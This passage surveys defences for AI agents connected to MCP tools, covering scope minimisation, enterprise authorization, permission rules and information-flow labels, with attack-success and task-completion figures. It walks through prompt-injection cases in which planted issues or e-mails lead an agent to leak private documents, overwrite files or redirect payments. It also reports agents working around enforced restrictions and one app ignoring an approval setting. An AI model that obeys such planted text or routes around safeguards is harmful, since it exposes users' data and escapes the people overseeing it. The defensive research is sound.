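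The sum runs over all scopes *s*. The value *x*(*s*) is 1 if the program chooses the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and each scope's weight is based on how many operations it permits. Choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately can permit more operations than choosing scopes for the whole plan together. Suppose one operation can run under scope P or R, and another under Q or R. P and Q permit five operations each, with none in common, while R permits six. Choosing separately gives P and Q, which together permit ten operations, but R alone covers the plan and permits only six.

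If the solution includes a scope that the agent doesn't yet hold, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse. It then checks each call against the granted scopes. It also keeps the user's real credentials from the agent, so the agent can't obtain them by submitting a harmless plan and then use them for something else.

The researchers applied the solver to connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector listed read-only tools that needed scopes covering 32 operations, but it requested scopes covering 50, including some that change or delete mail. Language models were unreliable at choosing scopes, with proprietary models matching the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, not counting the time users took to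 answer.

Which set of scopes is smallest depends on how the program measures size. Counting operations gives deleting an e-mail the same weight as reading a label. Developers can weight operations differently, but they then have to decide how much worse one is than another. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes can both be sufficient without either containing the other, and the principle of granting no more than necessary then doesn't determine which is safer.

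MiniScope also still needs a person to answer permission requests. Its developers simulated three months of Gmail use, and 18% to 60% of requests led to a question, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user can avoid later questions by choosing "Always allow", but the agent then keeps that access for future tasks. In the developers' example of a successful defence, an e-mail tells the agent to delete it after replying. The user then sees a request for full access to the mailbox and must refuse it to stop the deletion. If the user has already granted full access, the deletion goes ahead without a question. The developers explicitly exclude attacks that stay within granted permissions.

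### When the organisation consents for its employees

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (June 18, 2026) announced a stable extension that removes the separate consent screen for each server. The extension relies on the company's identity provider, the service that manages employees' accounts and sign-ins, where administrators decide which groups and roles may use which MCP servers. When an employee signs in to the host, the client obtains a signed statement from the identity provider and exchanges it for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server.

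This saves large organisations a great deal of work. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes a customer that connected 2,000 employees this way with no extra steps for them. Because renewing access no longer interrupts anyone, administrators can shorten token lifetimes, so people who leave the company lose access sooner. Administrators can also require employees to connect through the company's identity provider, which prevents them from linking a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

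The method works only if the identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server all support it. Okta was the only identity provider at launch, and seven suppliers of MCP servers, including Atlassian and Figma, took part. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack joined when the feature became generally available in Claude.

When an administrator sets up servers centrally, employees no longer decide whether their agent should connect to a particular one. The evidence on confirmation prompts suggests that many would have approved the consent screens without much thought, and an administrator who has time to review a server may well judge it better. But the administrator decides for everyone in a role and knows less about each employee's task. An employee who connects servers one at a time might never give the agent that reads the public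 tracker access to private documents. With central set-up, both connections may be there from the first login, so more sessions start with the whole lethal trifecta.

*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the Model Context Protocol's official description of the extension, calls the older, user-driven model ideal for consumer applications because it lets individuals control what can access their data. Central control seems better for companies, provided that administrators start with narrow scopes and don't connect every approved server to every agent. Otherwise, the added convenience removes one of the few chances for somebody to notice a dangerous combination of access rights.

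The identity provider has no role once the agent starts making calls. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) explains that the extension controls whether a client can connect and with what scope, but doesn't inspect the traffic that follows. The company could withhold the reply scope from everyone who doesn't answer customers. Support staff need that scope, so a different check would have to distinguish a helpful reply from one that leaks a document.

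## Can rules written in advance decide which calls run?

The host can check a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so a check on individual calls can be narrower than a scope. Permission rules allow a call, deny it or send it to the user for approval. They can depend on the tool, the arguments and the context, such as the current task or what the agent has already read. For example, the reply scope covers every reply on the tracker, but a rule could allow replies to issue 12 and send all others to the employee.

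*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes how a restriction can be lost between systems. For example, a policy that allows sending one summary to Alice becomes a credential for sending mail. The mail service then checks only that the credential is valid, so every check passes even though none enforces that the recipient is Alice.

Enforcing some limits also requires keeping count across the whole task. A rule that caps each purchase at $100 permits ten purchases of $99, and two agents that are each allowed one purchase can make two between them.

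### When rules conflict or none applies

Suppose the company forbids its agents to post on the tracker, and the employee allows replies to issue 12. Both rules match a reply to that issue. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts every rule that forbids a call ahead of the rules that allow it, so the employee's exception never takes effect. A working proxy that Yan built, separate from the experiment with volunteers, applies the most restrictive matching rule.

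*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a program, Conleash, that instead applies the narrowest matching rule, so an exception overrides the general rule. If the narrowest rules disagree, Conleash asks the user. This is more convenient, but one careless approval can undo a sensible general rule, so Conleash also lets users set prohibitions that no approval can override.

When no rule mentions a call, Progent blocks it and the other two programs ask the user. None of them allows the call by default, because rule authors can't foresee every tool. Dropbox's connector, for example, gained tools that can destroy data, and a policy that listed only forbidden tools would have allowed them. A forgotten rule makes a step fail if the default is "deny", but may lead to the loss of a document if the default is "allow". Asking the user is a compromise, but when an agent works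 overnight and nobody is available to answer, its host has to treat "ask" as "deny".

### Who states the policy, and what enforces it

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that support separate policies for individual users, and tried out five commercial agents. They compared how users state what they want, how the system turns that into a policy it can apply, and what checks the agent's actions. In five of the proposed systems, the user states no policy, and a model infers one from the request or other context. Six accept policies in ordinary language. The rest offer fixed choices, data labels or structured rules, and one accepts program code.

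Of the 21 proposals, twelve try to keep the user's effort low and eleven use a formal specification that a program can analyse. Twelve enforce the policy deterministically, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner conclude that no proposal combines all three properties, but their lists place one system, FORGE, in all three groups, so the gap may be narrower than they suggest. None of the proposals comes with a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

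The commercial agents, which the researchers tested in May and June 2026, mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. In Claude's chat application, Claude created e-mail drafts without asking, even though the researchers had set that action to "Needs approval". They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions. A setting that the host displays but doesn't enforce can be worse than no setting, because users rely on it.

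Most of the products had menus for editing permissions later, whereas only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke them. However, the researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

### Progent: a model drafts the rules, and a solver compares them

Progent sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules. A rule states whether it allows or forbids, names a tool and sets conditions on the arguments. For the employee's summary, one rule could be:

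`allow write_document when { name == "Open issues summary" }`

A second rule would allow the agent to read open issues. If a planted issue then leads the agent to request a private document or post a reply, neither rule matches and Progent blocks the call. It also blocks attempts to overwrite the release plan, which the agent's narrow token would have permitted. Like the narrow token, Progent can't keep a false statement out of the summary. By default, Progent sends the agent an error message with the reason for a refusal, so the agent can continue with the permitted part of the task. A rule can instead stop the agent or refer the call to the user.

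Few employees would write such rules for every request, so a model drafts them from the request before the agent has read any outside text. Some requests don't contain enough information for this. In Progent's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. The list includes summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, which requires more tools. Progent therefore updates its policy as follows.

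1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It doesn't see the tool's result at this point, so text in that result can't influence the decision.
2. If a change may be needed, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, compares the two policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A*(*P′*) the set that the new one allows, the solver checks whether *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).
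4. If so, the new policy only narrows the old one, and Progent applies it. If the new policy would allow even one additional call, Progent treats it as an expansion and requires approval.

In the example, adding the Slack tool expands the set of allowed calls, and restricting the tool to the user's own account narrows it. One of the recent e-mails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to draft a rule that allows sending mail, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it. This guarantees that the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals, but not that the first policy was right or that the approver is careful.

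Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules.

| Arrangement | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, another collection of simulated attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as before on both collections. The 1.0% shows that the model seldom drafted a rule that let an attack through, but it doesn't test the guarantee, because the approver in that arrangement accepted everything. The 0% depends on an approver who never grants unrestricted payments or adds a malicious address, and Anthropic's testers did much worse than that. The approver would at least have fewer questions to answer, since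 only 6% of the updates were expansions. But the legitimate expansion and the malicious one in the example both come from text in an e-mail, so the approver still has to tell them apart.

Progent requires extra model requests during the task. The version that works without changes to the agent can't check tools built into the host, and no version checks the agent's written answers. The researchers left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, because a booking at the wrong hotel can stay within the rules. In an outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand. It also warns that an attacker's text in a tool result could lead Progent to loosen its policy. The solver refers such a change to an approver, but a careless approver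 can still allow it.

### Conleash: an approval with limits

Conleash keeps the convenience of clicking "Always allow" for a tool but limits what the approval covers. A model describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting. When Conleash asks for approval, it offers several scopes, for example one file, its folder or the folder above. A later call runs without a prompt only if it stays within the approved limits on all four properties.

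With Conleash, the employee could approve writes only to the summaries folder. If a planted issue later led the agent to overwrite a release plan in another folder, Conleash would require a new approval. Unlimited approval of the writing tool would have allowed both writes.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. They counted 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, and Conleash caught 278 (95.5%). An "always allow" setting for each tool caught none. However, the researchers identified these calls using Conleash's own definition of a limit. The result therefore shows that Conleash applies its definition reliably, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm the program prevents, because many of the calls may have been harmless.

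In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. Earlier approvals let 41.9% of calls run without a new prompt. This is useful for unattended agents because people seem willing to decide more in advance when the choice is concrete and limited.

The weak point is the model that describes the calls. Fixed logic decides each call from the four properties the model assigns, so a wrong description can lead to a wrong decision. In a test on 984 partly synthetic sessions, Conleash also missed 15 of the 356 steps that violated an absolute prohibition. Most of the misses involved conditions that its rule language can't express, such as whether an e-mail address belongs to someone outside the company. The model takes 4.69 seconds per call, while the logic takes 8.2 milliseconds. Without stored results,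 the model would add more than three minutes to the employee's 41 calls. Conleash also assumes that servers are honest.

### AgentBound: a manifest for each server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to the server instead of the call. The server's developer supplies a manifest listing the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. Before the server starts, the user approves specific folders and addresses within the listed kinds. AgentBound then runs the server in a closed environment that blocks all other access.

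AgentBound can stop actions that rules about tool calls don't cover. In one test, a malicious map server secretly replaced the address of Google's map service with another, and AgentBound blocked the connection to it. It could also prevent the company's tracker server from contacting an internal machine. But the tracker server must be able to reach the tracker, so a reply containing a stolen document would still go out. In tests, AgentBound also failed to stop a poisoned description that redirected a cryptocurrency payment, because the payment used a permitted connection.

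Most of the protection comes from naming the specific folders and network addresses a server may use. Rules that name only the kinds of resource don't restrict much. Of the 296 popular servers examined, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both.

A model can draft the manifests from a server's code. The researchers sent 96 drafts to the servers' maintainers, most of whom never replied. Of the 21 verdicts they received, 17 were favourable, which they report as an accuracy of 80.9%. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the model's version was identical for 28. In the rest, the model left out 23 permissions and added six. AgentBound blocks whatever the manifest doesn't list, so an omission may break a feature but doesn't expose anything. An extra permission gives the server access that it doesn't need.

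### Who should write the rules?

Users know best what they want, but they often put off the decision. Most of the rules that Yan's participants wrote told the agent to ask. Users' rules can also be too vague. Conleash correctly translated 45 of the 48 prohibitions its participants wrote, but failed on wording such as "don't touch my photos".

Developers know what their server needs but not what a particular user is trying to do, so a file server's manifest has to allow for every folder a user might choose. A dishonest developer can also request more than the server needs, and users who approve prompts without reading them may well grant it.

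Progent lets an organisation place organisation-wide rules above the rules for a task. A task's rules then can't undo the organisation's prohibitions, but under Progent's published procedure they can't narrow its permissions either. If a company allows all its agents to read private documents, the policy for one task can't withdraw that permission while the agent reads the public tracker. An organisation that uses such a system should therefore mainly write prohibitions and leave permissions to the task's rules.

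A model that derives rules from the request can adapt them to each task with little human effort, but it may still choose the wrong tools. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of useful ones. The model may also write exact rules for a bad plan. Wei and Xiong give the example of a report that an agent could draft locally or by sending company records to an outside analysis service. Even the smallest set of permissions for the second plan allows a disclosure that the first plan doesn't need.

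Everyday rules such as "never delete anything" also require someone to decide which tools can delete. Yan's proxy uses Claude Sonnet 5 to label each tool based on its name, description and schema. Yan compared the model's labels with those of three people on 120 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. When a rule blocked a whole category of action, relying on the model's labels let through 14% of the tools that belonged in the category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that didn't. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

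The fallback helped so little because the model was usually confident even when it was wrong. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs. Real error rates could be lower, because the sample was deliberately hard, or higher, because the people who set the correct labels saw only the same descriptions as the model and Yan didn't test deceptive ones. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A company with a few dozen tools could avoid much of this risk by having an engineer label them once and check the labels after each update.

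### What enforced rules cost the agent

Strict rules can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this with 12 coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks done through typed commands. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies. The first imposed no restrictions, and the second removed administrator rights. The third and strictest also limited the network to a fixed list of addresses and made most of the file system read-only. The operating system enforced the rules, and the agents learned of them only when an action failed.

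Under the strictest policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run.

| Agent's model | Change in tasks completed | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 percentage points | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 percentage points | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 percentage points | +21.4% |

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy forbade. Without those tasks, the losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points and were concentrated in tasks whose standard solution broke a rule. The average success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new, permitted solution, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked. An organisation could therefore estimate how much a policy would lower success rates by checking beforehand whether known solutions to its common tasks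 would still work.

These restrictions apply to files, networks and system rights, not to MCP calls, so the percentages may not carry over to an agent that reads issues and writes documents. The agents received only bare error messages, whereas Progent's refusals include an explanation, which might reduce wasted effort. The benchmark measures how much the policies hinder the agents but doesn't measure how many attacks they stop.

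The agents' reaction to a refusal matters for security. They rarely gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks in full and found that nearly all the extra cost came from working around the obstacle, for example by building a blocked program from its source code. This persistence is useful when the workaround is harmless, but an agent misled by a planted issue may be just as persistent. A rule that blocks one tool therefore protects little if another tool can produce the same effect.

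## Can tracking where data came from guarantee security?

A host can also attach restrictions to the data itself that apply whichever tool the agent uses. In information flow control, the host labels data by source and permitted readers, and blocks calls that would break the rules for those labels. Computer scientists have studied the method since the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, develops a version for AI agents.

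### Two labels and two rules

The source label marks data as untrusted if an outsider could have written any of it, and as trusted otherwise. The reader label lists the people who may see the data. In the company's case, an issue from the tracker is untrusted, and everyone may read it. A private document that only employees can edit is trusted, and only employees may read it. Costa and colleagues treat the user's own request as trusted and public.

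The host can't reliably tell which parts of a language model's input influenced its output, so it assumes that all of them did. If the model produces *z* from *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows.

- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*), which means the people who may read both.

For example, if Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. The model's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Adding more data to the context can make this label stricter but never looser.

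Before each call, the host checks two rules.

1. Source rule: a consequential action runs only if the context that led to it and the arguments it uses are trusted.
2. Reader rule: a call that passes on data runs only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

The reader rule lets only permitted readers receive private data, and the source rule prevents untrusted text from determining consequential actions. These were the first two requirements for an agent whose calls nobody confirms.

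### The four tools, label by label

The labels change as follows when the agent meets the planted issue while preparing the employee's summary.

| Event | Host's decision | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | None needed | Trusted, everyone may read |
| The agent reads the issues | Allows it, because reading changes nothing | Untrusted, everyone may read |
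| The agent obeys the planted issue and reads a private document | Allows it, for the same reason | Untrusted, only staff may read |
| The agent tries to post the document's text on the tracker | Refuses it under both rules | Unchanged |

The host will block the last call however persuasively the attacker words the instruction, because it compares labels and doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Paraphrasing or translating the document wouldn't help the attacker either, because anything the model writes after reading it has the label of the whole context. A filter that searches outgoing text for secrets lacks this protection against rewording.

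The same rules block the summary even when there is no attack. The context becomes untrusted as soon as the agent reads the first issue. The source rule then forbids writing a document, which is consequential because it may overwrite something people rely on. The reader rule alone would permit the summary, because staff may read public issues. But if the host dropped the source rule for documents, a planted issue could make the agent overwrite the release plan.

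Companies also sometimes want to publish private text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a call that sends data run if it satisfies either rule. An employee can then have a private document published, as long as the agent decides on the call before it reads anything untrusted. The theft in the table still fails, because it breaks both rules. But a planted issue could make the agent post nonsense on the tracker, as long as the post contained nothing private.

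The summary fails because the model that chooses the actions has also read the issues. Several designs solve this by dividing the work between two models, a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

### CaMeL: a plan written before any reading

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works.

1. A planner model reads the user's request, but no tool results, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
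2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, it applies a policy to the call, its arguments and their tags.

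For the employee's request, the program could be as short as this:

```
issues = read_open_issues()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise these issues", issues)
write_document("Open issues summary", summary)
```

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, so it can corrupt the summary but can't add a line to the program. The planner, which never reads the issues, chooses the document's name. A policy can require a trusted name while accepting an untrusted body, which allows the summary and protects the release plan.

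Separating the models isn't enough. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker can do harm without giving any instruction, for example by supplying the bank account for a correctly planned payment. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program looks up Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and then sends him a message. Someone who posts a false address there receives the message, even though every step follows the plan. CaMeL can catch this because its tags let a policy refuse an address that came from an untrusted source.

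CaMeL's protection assumes that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written suitable policies. It doesn't come with a full formal proof. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the original CaMeL paper listed the lack of formality as a limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects to the use of Python because its flexible features make it hard to predict where information can go.

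Accounts of CaMeL's performance differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks used to test Progent, with comparable task performance. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar defences reduce task completion by up to 30% on the same collection. The kind of task probably matters more than the wording of either summary. CaMeL's planner has to set out every step in advance, which works when the request describes the whole job. On AgentDyn, a collection of tasks in which unexpected steps arise, CaMeL completed no tasks, according to that benchmark's developers.

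Having the whole program in advance makes it possible to check it before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, translates the program into a diagram of every path it could take and checks rules about the order of events. One such rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident team. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner as a counterexample, and the planner tries again. This suits overnight jobs, where a plan that breaks a rule would otherwise fail after hours of work. The check treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

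### FIDES: hiding text while the agent plans

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner work one step at a time. When a tool returns something that would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or to a quarantined model without its contents entering the context. The planner can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the stricter label.

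This allows some tasks in which the next step depends on what a stranger wrote, such as reading three e-mails and creating a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The agent fetches the e-mails, and FIDES hides their text in variables.
2. The quarantined model reads them and answers whether there is a meeting request. FIDES accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planner opens the answer.
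4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date, time and participants into a new variable.
5. The planner creates the entry from that variable.

In step 3, one bit of untrusted information reaches the planner. This breaks the strict source rule, but Costa and colleagues argue that a policy can reasonably accept it because a single "yes" can't contain an instruction. A false "yes" could still produce an unwanted calendar entry.

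Costa and colleagues prove that their checking method can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of calls, the effects outsiders can observe would be the same if the private data had been different. The proof doesn't cover what outsiders learn from the choice of sequence. If an agent posts "We are looking into it" only when a private document confirms a fault, the public learns something about the document even though the agent copied no text from it. Preventing this kind of leak too would require forbidding nearly every public action after the agent had read anything private. The proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and the system relies on correct labels and accurate tool descriptions.

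In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. With FIDES's rules switched off, 21 succeeded against it, so hiding the text stopped most of them. With the rules on, AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected and reclassified them, which brought the count to zero. They made such corrections when, for example, an attack only altered text or the policy allowed the action.

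The cost appears in the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four areas, the rules cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only eight percentage points of that loss. FIDES did worst in travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, its completion rate in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

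The zero is less informative than it looks, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) reports that current frontier models resist them without any defence. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test for agents that use a web browser. The attacker chooses the model's output whenever the model has read untrusted content, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model resists injected instructions.

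SPIDES applies information flow control to individual parts of a web page. It blocked all 56 attacks on a network of 28 test websites and completed 67% to 86% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data moves between websites but doesn't restrict what happens within one. These results are much better evidence for label-based rules than another report of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo, although the same developers built SPIDES and the test.

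### How many questions remain?

Comparing completion rates can be unfair to these systems. An unprotected agent finishes more tasks, but a careful company would make it ask for approval before each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore hold security fixed and count how often a person must step in. Every agent they compare needs approval for any call its rules can't clear. The ordinary agent has no labels, so it asks about every consequential call.

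They use this measure to test Prudentia, an extension of FIDES. Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and rules, so the planner can avoid opening a variable that would block a later step. The planner also has to explain its plan before opening a variable. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | With at most one per task | With no limit | Total approvals in completed tasks |
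|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, with labels | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

For an unattended agent, the results without approvals matter most. Under that condition, Prudentia completed about twice as many tasks as the ordinary agent, and as many as the ordinary agent completed with unlimited approvals. When approvals were allowed, Prudentia needed about one for every 11 tasks it completed across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, while FIDES needed about one for every two.

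Michael and Roesner's survey of permission systems nevertheless criticises Prudentia for placing a heavy burden on users. The criticism is fair when the model is weaker. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals against 7.8 for FIDES, and it completed fewer tasks without help (42.5% against 50.3%). The counts also leave out failed tasks, in which agents often retried the same forbidden action, and a real user would have seen those approval requests too.

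A more serious problem is that Kolluri and colleagues' fixed level of security assumes a reviewer who approves every legitimate request and stops every call that stems from an attack. Anthropic's testers fell far short of that, so the guarantee can fail wherever a person still has to approve a call.

Prudentia also makes some of the user's decisions more consequential. It can ask the user to endorse a text, which the planner then treats as trusted. If a harmless e-mail contains ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the user overlooks an instruction planted in the e-mail, it can influence everything the agent does afterwards, whereas approving ten calls separately would give the user ten chances to notice the problem.

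Zverev and colleagues also compared approvals at equal security by making two rival browser systems ask about every call that might break SPIDES's rules. They allowed at most eight approvals per task, and SPIDES completed more tasks than either rival with every model.

#### GAAP: questions about data instead of calls

GAAP guarantees less than FIDES but also assumes less. It protects private data even if an attacker controls the model, the request or some of the servers. It doesn't protect the integrity of the user's files or accounts, so a planted issue could still make an agent overwrite the release plan.

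*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that stores each permission as a pair of a data item and a recipient. For example, a user may allow an airline to receive their passport number. GAAP tracks the item through the agent's plan and asks the user only if it has no stored answer for that pair. It also logs past disclosures. If the airline's confirmation might contain the passport number, GAAP checks for permission before the agent forwards the confirmation to a friend.

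In a test with 100 tasks, 80 of which were variations on the other 20, stored permissions reduced GAAP's questions from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. About half of the remaining questions concerned sharing data with the model itself, since GAAP treats the model's provider as an outsider. Conseca, a system in which a model writes the policy, asked only 0.2 questions per task but gave weaker protection. Five of the seven types of attack in the study succeeded against Conseca on at least some tasks, while none succeeded against GAAP.

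GAAP's agent has to write detailed plans, including many branches it never uses. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, this raised the cost of running the model 2.9 times and the average time per task from 28 to 188 seconds. The delay may not matter for an overnight job, but it would for someone waiting for the result. GAAP completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent and 10% fewer on AgentDyn.

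### Blocking less, or recovering from a block

If an agent reads one untrusted page too early, it can lose the ability to finish. One response is to write narrower rules. FORGE records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action, and checks the record against rules written in Datalog, a language for database queries. In an example from Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a rule blocks an action if all three of these conditions hold:

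`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The lethal trifecta can be written as a rule that refuses an action only if it sends something outside the company, was influenced by untrusted input, and depends on sensitive data. This rule would allow the employee's summary and refuse the public reply with private text. It would also allow an agent influenced by a planted issue to overwrite the release plan, because nothing leaves the company, so the company would need another rule to prevent that.

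Palumbo and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo, FORGE has about the same attack rate as information flow control and completes substantially more tasks. Its guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, and it holds only if FORGE's record of influences is complete.

APPA keeps strict labels but gives a blocked agent permitted ways to continue. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a call fails a check on trust or readers, no further reading can make it pass, so the host has to offer another option. A person or an approved program can authorise that exact call once, a trusted program can remove the sensitive parts, or the agent can do the risky reading in a separate branch. The branch starts with a copy of the context. When it ends, the host discards what the branch read, and the main context keeps its old label.

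Their example is an agent that reads a public issue tracker and updates internal databases. The branch reads an issue and returns only a ticket number, a component name and a severity from a fixed list. These fields can't hold an instruction, but the attacker can still choose a false severity, so whoever sets up the system has to decide whether to trust that value. The channel rejects free text, so the employee's written summary couldn't come back this way with a trusted label.

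In 1,320 test runs with three models, no attack succeeded against APPA, and it completed 64% to 91% of the tasks. Those runs repeated just 44 task designs, so they cover far fewer than 1,320 different situations. On a separate set of office tasks, APPA completed about 88% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Completion fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without suggested remedies, which supports the claim that recovery prevents much of the loss.

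In the same office tasks, 26% to 35% of attacks succeeded against FIDES. This doesn't show that FIDES's method is weaker, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies lacked several restrictions the tasks were designed to test, such as exactly who may receive a message.

### Who labels the data from MCP servers?

All these guarantees depend on correct labels, which MCP doesn't provide because its proposed fields for trust and sensitivity are still drafts. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gives a clear baseline, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

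In the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, users often label their own request but not outside data or tools. Stanley and colleagues propose a public library of MCP server descriptions that anyone could inspect, and they estimate that describing a server takes minutes. A description can make the questions that users see much more specific. For example, GAAP asks whether to share `feedback.txt` with a named recipient, instead of whether to share all the user's files with everyone the mail server can reach.

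When a label is missing, the outcome depends on the system's default. GAAP treats an undescribed server as able to return anything it has ever received. APPA marks the source as unknown and blocks the first sensitive call that depends on it, unless an approved program can determine the label. SPIDES relies on website operators to label content, and it treats unlabelled content on a site the user trusts as trusted and public. An operator who forgets to mark customer reviews leaves the agent open to whatever the reviewers write. This default saves work, but it is risky where labelling is new and incomplete.

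The company could start with one label per server, treating everything from the tracker as untrusted and everything from the document server as readable only by staff. That would be enough for the summary. But the finished summary is a private document that contains strangers' text. If the host trusts every document from that server, a planted instruction that survives in the summary will reach the next day's agent with a trusted label. In FIDES's formal model, stored data keeps its label, but an ordinary document server has nowhere to store one. The host would have to keep a record of which documents its agents wrote from untrusted material. GAAP's log does something similar for private data, but not for untrusted text.

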